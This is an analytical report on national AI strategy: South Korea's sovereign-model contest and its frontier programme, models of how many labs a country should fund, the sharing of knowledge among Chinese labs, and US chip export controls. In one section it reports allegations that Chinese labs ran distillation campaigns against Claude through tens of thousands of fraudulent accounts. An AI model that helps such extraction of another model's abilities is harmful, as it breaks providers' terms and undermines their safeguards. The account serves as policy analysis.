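The index counted for a quarter of the contest's total score, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only about four points out of 100. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry said Motif did worse on usability and practical application. By contrast, Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom had already deployed its model on a large scale.

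Motif objected that its model had received the lowest total despite having the best benchmark score, and asked for the detailed results (Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Some people in the industry suspected that Motif had trained for the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*), but the elimination stood.

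The ministry's choice is defensible if the aim is a model that South Koreans will use, but it is a poor way to raise the capability of the country's best model. South Korea's best score didn't fall in August, because Motif's model, which set it, still exists. But the state stopped supplying Motif with chips, and the best model among the remaining teams scored ten points lower.

The contest's chips alone would not have been enough to reach the frontier anyway, though companies can add their own. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to 안. Even if one B200 matches three older H100s, the allocation is less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, six months of uninterrupted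 training would total about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a sixth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

### A larger bet on fewer labs

The 95 percent target was out of reach by September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index on 3 September and was not in first place, according to *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026), so a model would have needed at least 58 points to meet the target. Motif's score of 47 was at most 77 percent of the leading score, and the best remaining team's score was at most 61 percent of it.

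The government responded by proposing a second programme, which would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in frontier AI, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, as Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The state will take a stake instead of giving a grant, and companies must raise matching private money.

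Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained the change in an interview, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether the existing teams could catch up if each simply got more chips. The companies and experts agreed that South Korea had to concentrate its resources. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and suggested aiming for a model nearly as good as the best open Chinese models.

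The money makes that aim conceivable but far from certain. Anthropic spends $3.5 billion on compute and infrastructure in about a month. In *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, 서 (2026) reports that an opposition lawmaker described the whole programme as 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. At the same exchange rate, 16 trillion won is about $12 billion, similar to what DeepSeek alone is trying to raise. Without the private share, South Korea would have less than a third of that amount.

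The ministry first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament that the ministry dropped this plan because giving 10,000 or more chips to companies chosen for a much smaller programme would look like favouritism. The new competition is therefore open to other companies (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*), and Motif or Naver could return through it. Ryu said the finalists might get some advantage, but not one that would distort how the money is used.

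The original contest continues, with more emphasis on models for industry and public services. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes. He says companies and public bodies will probably prefer the frontier programme's model if that programme succeeds. Bae responds that many industrial uses require a cheaper or more specialised model.

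South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to develop a top-tier model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The ministry intends to choose the recipients around February and start in March. As of October it hadn't decided whether to create a new company for the project. The chosen lab will need time to install the chips and then perhaps three months for a training run, so the programme is unlikely to affect the country's best score before the second half of 2027.

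### Public funding in India and the United Arab Emirates

India has spread its support more widely than South Korea. Its national AI programme offers subsidised computing power to many teams, including the start-up Sarvam and the university-led group BharatGen. One team's failure shouldn't matter much, but South Korea's experience suggests that small allocations won't get any team close to the frontier. The most important news from India would be a decision to give one team a much larger share.

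The United Arab Emirates develops AI models mainly at state-backed institutes in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence also develops models. Stanford HAI's 2024 report lists four foundation models from the country and none from South Korea. Having two institutes offers limited protection against funding cuts if both depend on the same government for money. That government's budget and its access to American chips matter more for forecasts than the number of institutes.

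South Korea's approach was initially closer to India's but is becoming more like the Emirates'. This raises the score the country could reach if the chosen lab does well, but also makes its result depend more on which lab it chooses.

### Would company news have helped?

South Korea's results in 2026 are a small test of this advice. LG had the best benchmark result in the first round, with 33.6 points out of 40, and in June its K-EXAONE was still described as the country's top model on the Intelligence Index. A forecaster who followed only LG would have based the August forecast on its next model, which scored 31, while the country's best model scored 47.

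Following the companies closely would have helped a little. Motif had joined the contest in February and had already built its own language, image and video models, so it belonged on any list of labs that might take the lead. But few forecasters would have made it the favourite, because former employees of an AI infrastructure company had founded it only the year before, and its 2025 large language model had just 12.7 billion parameters.

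LG's explanation came too late to be useful. After the August results, the co-head of its research institute said the lab had greatly enlarged its model to compete with the frontier, and that this made its progress look slower for now (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

The test therefore supports a wide forecast more than it supports company research. Giving each of the four teams an equal chance of having the best model would have put Motif at 25 percent, probably higher than most people who knew the companies would have put it. But two rounds with different benchmarks are weak evidence, and South Korea has more labs than France or Canada.

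Revising an index can also make a country with one strong lab appear to jump overnight. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40 percent, and GPT-6 Astra moved up to second place.

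## What each extra lab adds to a country's best model

South Korea's plan to concentrate its chips assumes that one well-equipped lab will build a better model than several smaller ones. That is true if dividing the compute hurts the country's best model more than the extra attempts help it. A small statistical model can compare these two effects.

### The best of several labs

Suppose a country has *n* labs with equal resources. Each lab's result in a given year differs from what its resources would predict, because of luck. One lab may find a better training method while another spends months on an idea that fails. If this luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

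expected best result = expected result of one lab + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

The symbol σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a lab's result, in months of progress. About two-thirds of results fall within one σ of the expected value. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two labs' results, which is 0 if their luck is independent and 1 if they always have the same luck. The function m(n) is the average of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

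A fraction ρ of the variance σ² comes from causes that affect every lab equally, such as a chip shortage, and these can't put one lab ahead of another. The remaining variance, (1 − ρ)σ², comes from each lab's own luck, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, all luck is shared, so a country with ten labs gets no better a model than a country with one.

The value of m(n) is 0 for one lab, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The second lab adds 0.56, but the tenth adds only 0.05. A country would need 14 labs to get twice the gain it gets from three.

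### Dividing a fixed supply of compute

The formula assumes that a new lab takes nothing from the others. If the country has a fixed number of chips, each of *n* equal labs gets only 1/*n* of them. Let K be the number of months of progress that ten times as much compute is worth. Then

net gain = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n) − K × log₁₀(n)

For illustration, suppose that K is 10 months, σ is 3 months and ρ is 0.5. These are invented numbers.

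| Labs | Gain from variety, months | Loss from division, months | Net result, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.0 | −6.7 |

The country's best model is strongest with a single lab. Splitting the chips between two labs would improve it only if K were below 4 months or σ were above about 7.5 months. If a two-way split doesn't help, a larger one doesn't either, because each further lab adds less variety relative to the loss from dividing the chips.

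The table also treats the loss as constant, which makes sense only if the labs learn one another's methods. If they keep their methods secret, a lab with less research compute falls further behind every year. Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, a lab with a third of the research compute and the same number of researchers would progress at 61 percent of the pace. It would be 4.7 months behind after one year and 9.4 months behind after two. Differences due to independent luck also accumulate, but more slowly. Their standard deviation is only 41 percent larger after two years than after one.

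### Labs that bring their own compute

If each new lab brings as many chips as each existing lab has, there is no loss from splitting chips among labs. Three labs then put the country 1.8 months ahead of where one lab would, and ten put it 3.3 months ahead.

The United States is closer to this case, because its labs raise their own money. But they all need chips from the same few manufacturers, so a newcomer that outbids its rivals leaves them with fewer chips. China is closer to having a fixed supply, because export controls limit what all its labs can buy. South Korea is in between, because the state's chips are a fixed supply but the private money that companies must raise adds to the total.

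New labs rarely start with as many chips as the leader, and a smaller lab adds much less. The next table uses the same invented numbers and adds a second lab to a country that has one.

| New lab's compute, compared with the leader's | Months behind on average | Chance of beating the leader | Expected gain in the country's best model, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Half | 3.0 | 16% | 0.25 |
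| A quarter | 6.0 | 2% | 0.02 |
| A tenth | 10.0 | 0.04% | Less than 0.001 |

Adding a lab with half the leader's compute brings the country's best model forward by about a week. Labs with a tenth of the leader's compute hardly matter, however many there are, unless one of them makes a discovery that would be almost impossible if discoveries followed a bell curve.

### How much of a lab's success compute explains

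These results depend heavily on K, the value of extra compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" is their name for methods that one developer has and others lack. They combined each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this equation:

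ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50 percent would reach about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

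Dividing an effect by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.69, and 0.69 / 0.79 is about 0.88, so developers in late 2024 could reach a given score with about 7.5 (10^0.88) times less compute than in early 2023. Differences between developers were often larger. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

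Yet Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. They base this on the best models in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, which is 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
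| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

By this calculation, compute alone would have produced more than the entire improvement.

The choice of models makes compute look more important than it probably was. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is more than four times the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database in December 2026, which was 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also too low, because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier.

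Together, these two choices imply that frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold in 19 months. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which would be tenfold in 19 months. A tenfold increase would contribute 0.79 in log-odds, about the same as shared methods.

Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 for shared methods. Compute's contribution is still the largest, but it is about twice that of shared methods instead of four times.

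### Why Anthropic gives algorithms the credit

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), however, reports that Kaplan attributes most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress. Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its training compute figures include reinforcement learning.

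Anthropic also believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家. The data up to March 2025 don't show this. Estimates by Mertens and colleagues imply that Anthropic was about 9 times as efficient as a small developer and OpenAI about 10 times, but these estimates are far too uncertain to rank the two companies. Any large advantage Anthropic has is therefore probably more recent.

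Kaplan and the "secret sauce" study can both be right, partly because the study leaves out reasoning models, even though reasoning was one of the biggest recent improvements in method. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't include the compute such models use while answering. Kaplan's figures show that GPT-4o and o1 had the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, the best model in the study, had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, although OpenAI had released o1 before it. Mertens and colleagues say that frontier progress depends less on scale when reasoning models are included, although compute remains the largest factor.

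Kaplan also uses "compute" in a different sense from the study. The study measures the operations in a model's own training run, but labs use far more compute to develop the methods behind the model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed for development doubled every year.

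Greater use of AI in research doesn't remove the need for research compute. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more research compute to match, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A country that divides its chips among several labs could therefore slow research at all of them, even if each lab still has enough chips for its final training run.

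The effects of some methods can't be separated neatly from the effect of compute, because the methods work better in larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. An analyst could credit the difference to the design or to the compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute became more valuable over time. Their estimates suggested it did, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

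### What tenfold compute is worth in months

We can also use estimates of algorithmic progress to check the 10 months in the illustration. A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, a lab with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute is 12 / log₁₀(G) months behind.

Training compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, but estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the usual estimate, about threefold a year for pre-training, with a new one of 16-fold to 60-fold. The new estimate tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and it includes post-training. Combining each estimate with the growth in compute gives these values of K:

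| Estimate | Yearly improvement in methods | K, months |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, pre-training only | 3-fold | 10.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 3.5-fold | 10.2 |
| Mertens and colleagues, larger models from major developers | 11-fold | 7.1 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, low | 16-fold | 6.5 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, high | 60-fold | 5.0 |

The illustration's K of 10 months is near the top of this range, so it probably overstates how much a country loses by dividing its chips. Even with a K of 5 months, though, splitting them between two labs loses 1.5 months and gains only 1.2. The highest rates also describe labs that are catching up, some of which can distil a stronger model. A country that already has the world's best model has no stronger one to distil, so its K is probably larger.

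### How much labs' results vary

The gain from variety depends on σ√(1 − ρ). The gaps between labs can indicate the size of this term, because shared luck doesn't affect them. On 1 September 2026, the five American labs with the most computing power had ECI scores between 155.2 and 162.5. Their standard deviation was 3.3 points, or 2.9 months of progress, compared with 2.1 months in the illustration. The standard deviation for China's five highest-scoring labs was 3.3 months.

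Some of that spread comes from differences in compute and release dates, so the part due to luck is smaller. Even if luck explained all 2.9 months and K were only 5, two American labs sharing a fixed supply of compute would gain 1.6 months and lose 1.5, a net gain of about 0.1 months.

A bell curve may also understate the chance of a rare breakthrough. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits in the samples economists have studied. If each lab's own luck followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, with the same standard deviation, three labs would gain about as much as before, while ten would gain 4.1 months instead of 3.3. That is still less than the 5 months ten labs would lose at the lowest value of K.

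A lab's luck can also last longer than a year, in which case a second lab adds more to the country's best model. ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in the second half of 2024. In late 2026, the forum user nostalgebraist broke this trend down by lab in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores had started rising faster, while Anthropic's kept rising at their old pace until late 2025, when that pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

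If Anthropic had been the only American lab, the country's progress would have sped up about a year later than it did. A year of progress at 6 points instead of 14 would have left the country's best model about 8 points behind, or seven months at the faster pace. That is far more than the 1.2 months that a second lab adds in the illustration, though it is only one case, chosen with hindsight. The gap might have been even larger, since Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's reasoning models.

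### Testing several designs before choosing one

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, argued that running parallel projects may be the most efficient approach in the early, cheap stages of development.

Scherer retells an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design is best. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise, development takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once but fully develops only one.

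| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time, months | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90 million | 58.0 | $148 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88 million | 50.8 | $139 million |
| 3 | 78% | $91 million | 46.5 | $137 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96 million | 43.9 | $140 million |

A second prototype saves time and money, and a third is worthwhile if delay is costly. Nelson therefore warned against dismissing competing projects as waste.

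The example fits AI labs only in part, because the Air Force pays for the expensive stage once, while rival labs each pay for a full training run. Nelson found the case for parallel work strongest when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In AI, the cheap stage is small experiments and trial runs, so a government with few chips might fund many teams early and concentrate its support later. South Korea's elimination rounds work roughly this way.

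One organisation can also test several ideas. In Scherer's extension of the example, the Air Force builds up to three prototypes, one at a time, starting another only if the last one disappoints. The expected cost falls to $80 million, but the expected time rises to 66 months. A lab with all of a country's chips could work this way or run several projects at once. Given the 41-fold difference in efficiency within companies, a single lab can probably produce a lot of variety. But Scherer notes that one organisation may favour certain broad approaches, which makes its attempts more alike. A second lab is most useful if its managers back ideas that the first lab's managers would reject.

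### Races and duplicated effort

Competition also changes how labs behave. In the patent-race models of Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), firms race to make the same discovery, and the first to make it takes the reward. Suppose each of *n* labs works independently and makes the discovery at an average rate of 0.05 a month. The expected wait until one of them makes it is 1 / (n × 0.05) months, or 20 months with one lab, 10 with two, 6.7 with three and 2 with ten.

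Ten labs working for two months use as much lab time as one lab working for 20, so a race isn't automatically wasteful. The waste comes from repeated work and from what each lab must spend just to enter, such as on its own data centres. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as more rivals join, but the discovery still comes sooner. Free entry can nevertheless attract too many firms, because each entrant considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much it reduces its rivals' chances.

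Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, objected that these models assumed the firms' risks were independent or, in one variant, perfectly correlated. In their own model, society benefits only from the better of two rivals' results, just as a country's frontier is defined only by its best model. They conclude that competition makes rivals' research faster, riskier and more alike than is best for society.

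An example shows why rivals choose projects that are too similar. Suppose each of two labs has a 50 percent chance of success, and they split the prize if both succeed. If they pursue the same idea, they succeed or fail together, so society has a 50 percent chance of getting the discovery. If they pursue independent ideas, that chance rises to 75 percent. But each lab's expected share of the prize rises only from 25 to 37.5 percent, because half of the benefit goes to its rival. A lab may therefore refuse to pay for a different approach even when it would be worth the cost to the country.

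Faster research improves a country's best model, and so does riskier research, because it increases σ. But more similar research increases ρ, so each extra lab adds less.

Labs can lose less from dividing a country's resources if they share what they learn. In Greenblatt's equation the exponents add up to one, so three labs that each have a third of the researchers and research chips together make as much progress as one lab with all of them, provided they don't repeat one another's work. But no single model benefits from all that progress unless the labs learn one another's methods. Sometimes they need very little information to do so. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimated that perhaps 25 organisations could have built one at the end of 1947 just from knowing that it was possible.

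Chinese labs share methods through open weights and through staff who change jobs. This sharing reduces the drawbacks of having several labs, but it also increases ρ, which reduces the benefit.

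## What labs in one country share

Chinese labs read one another's papers, hire one another's researchers, learn from the same American models and compete for the same chips. If one of these shared factors helps or hurts all of them at once, ten labs give the country far fewer than ten independent chances of a breakthrough.

### Five labs and one shared condition

Suppose each of five labs has a 20 percent chance of reaching some milestone this year. If their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent.

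Now suppose that no lab can succeed without something they all need, such as foreign chips, and that there is a 50 percent chance that they will have it. If they do, each lab has a 40 percent chance of success. Each lab's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 46 percent

If the five labs always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 percent.

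| | Independent labs | Labs with one shared condition | Labs that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two labs | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success, five labs | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one success, ten labs | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| Number of independent labs equivalent to the ten | 10 | 3.1 | 1 |

Here, even a correlation of 0.25 makes ten labs equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more labs hardly helps, because a hundred labs would still all fail whenever the shared condition failed.

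A shared condition also changes how a forecaster should react to news. If one of the five labs fails, the probability that the condition holds falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds falls from 44 to 33 percent. If the labs were independent, one failure would not change the forecast for the others. News about the condition itself matters more. If the labs get their chips, the chance of at least one success rises from 46 to 92 percent.

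### Papers, weights and people

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that Chinese labs usually publish a detailed technical paper with each major model. A method that works for one lab can therefore reach the others within months. The labs may also all pursue the same promising idea that turns out not to work.

Developers who build on the same open weights have more in common, because a fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities and faults from the original. Graylin reports that developers have made more than 180,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, those developers would all lose their next starting point at the same time.

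A model's weights reveal less about how to build it than a full training recipe would, so a newcomer can build on an open-weight model without learning how to train a better one. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data received 79 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025.

Labs also use papers and weights from other countries. The American company Cursor said it had trained its own coding model, Composer 2, but it had fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Openness in one country can therefore make labs in different countries more alike.

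Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Lin describes Chinese companies poaching each other's researchers, which spreads this knowledge quickly. American labs have similar links. The founders of both Anthropic and Thinking Machines include former OpenAI employees, who brought what they had learned there and probably also many of OpenAI's beliefs about what works.

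### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). If the allegations are true, four of China's five highest-scoring labs were learning from the same American company's models.

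Chinese researchers have also described some distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for coordinating several AI agents.

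Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised the subject in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry uses distillation.

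Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate. But it accuses the labs of using fake accounts and breaking its terms of service, and Tian doesn't address that accusation in the reply. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic holds the account records.

Graylin says labs also distil the models of other labs in their own country, and that distillation is easier to detect when the model being distilled is closed. American labs can monitor how customers use their models, but Chinese labs can't see what people do with downloaded weights. The lack of similar accusations from China is therefore weak evidence that American labs don't distil Chinese models.

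### How much distillation has helped

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The 29 million exchanges are about 2,700 times the number of examples in the first Shanghai project, but neither number measures how much the models improved.

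scaling01 looked for an effect in benchmark scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. This could be a sign of distillation, but scaling01 gives several other explanations. Catching up may be easier than discovering something new, and labs may have trained specifically for the kinds of tasks in the index. The comparison also focuses on the two Chinese labs that improved fastest.

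On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the pattern mostly disappears. scaling01's trend lines from the summer of 2026 show Z.ai gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and at least 18.1 for Anthropic. If distillation gave Chinese labs a large boost, it helped them keep pace with the American labs but not catch up.

A delay at Z.ai may be better evidence. The lab planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but hadn't done so by the 26th, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. An unnamed source said that American labs' improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, Z.ai depended on distillation enough that the safeguards helped delay its model. Z.ai still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, in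 the week of the 26th.

The safeguards affect several Chinese labs at once, which makes their delays more likely to coincide. But a lab that loses access to Claude may still be able to learn from another American model or from an open Chinese one.

### Chips as the main shared risk

Chips are harder to replace than a teacher model. A lab that can't distill another model can generate its own training data or hire people to write it, but it needs chips whichever method it uses.

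Akimitsu finds that suppliers become more concentrated further up the supply chain. Cloud computing has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,410, the same as a market split equally among about seven companies. High-bandwidth memory has an index of 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal companies, and packaging and chip-printing machines are near-monopolies with even higher indexes. A higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the final product, so the main danger is losing access to the input.

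This danger also exists in the United States. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google and Amazon, which design their own, so American labs depend less on Nvidia than Chinese ones do. But if the Taiwanese company TSMC couldn't package chips for six months, labs in both countries would be set back. The world frontier would advance more slowly, but the gap between the countries might hardly change.

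American export controls mainly hold back Chinese labs. The US government says that Moonshot got around them by buying restricted Nvidia chips and renting others abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Alibaba also had access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, according to a New York Times story that The Business Times mentions. A start-up and one of China's largest technology companies therefore reportedly relied on the same kind of workaround.

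Nvidia began restricting overseas cloud rentals to Chinese customers before the government did. According to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota in early November that reserved 51 percent for non-Chinese customers. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

### The rule on remote access

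A US rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. The American export-control agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using computers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese under the rule. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

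"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a lab can't easily avoid it by splitting a training run among them.

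The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies are exempt. This should make smuggling through those countries harder too.

Moonshot reacted within days by cancelling a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 chips for a year. Some of the computing power that Chinese labs give up may go to their rivals, because Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

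People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company usually waits six months between major releases, and expects to wait a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, the longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

The effect would be worse if each release brought only the usual improvement. If Moonshot released one model a year and each gained 6.3 ECI points, as Kimi K3 did, while the frontier gained 14 points a year, Moonshot would fall another six and a half months behind every year. That is probably too pessimistic, since a year's work should produce a larger improvement than six months'.

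A complete loss of access isn't certain either. BIS can grant licences and is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Chinese companies still have the smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues describe, although they expect more American legislation.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* points out that the chip rule and the measures against distillation arrived at about the same time. If a lab needs both chips and a teacher model, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of remaining available, the lab has a 49 percent chance of having both. That is almost the same as the probability of the shared condition in the five-lab example.

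### Chinese chips as a partial escape

Labs that train on Chinese chips don't need American permission. Graylin reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai are adapting models to Chinese chips, and that labs have already trained some models on them. Meituan, for example, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips.

This could help China's best model even if most labs stayed with Nvidia. Suppose that in the five-lab example, three labs need access to Nvidia chips and two need Chinese chips to be good enough. Each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding, independently of the other, and a lab whose condition holds has a 40 percent chance of success. Each lab's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one success is 59 percent, compared with 46 percent when all five labs share one condition.

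If every lab switched to Chinese chips, this advantage would disappear, because a shortfall in domestic production would affect them all. Graylin puts Chinese chip technology one or two generations behind the best Western products. Chinese chip designers also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three foreign companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes it harder for chip designers without American approval to use foreign factories.

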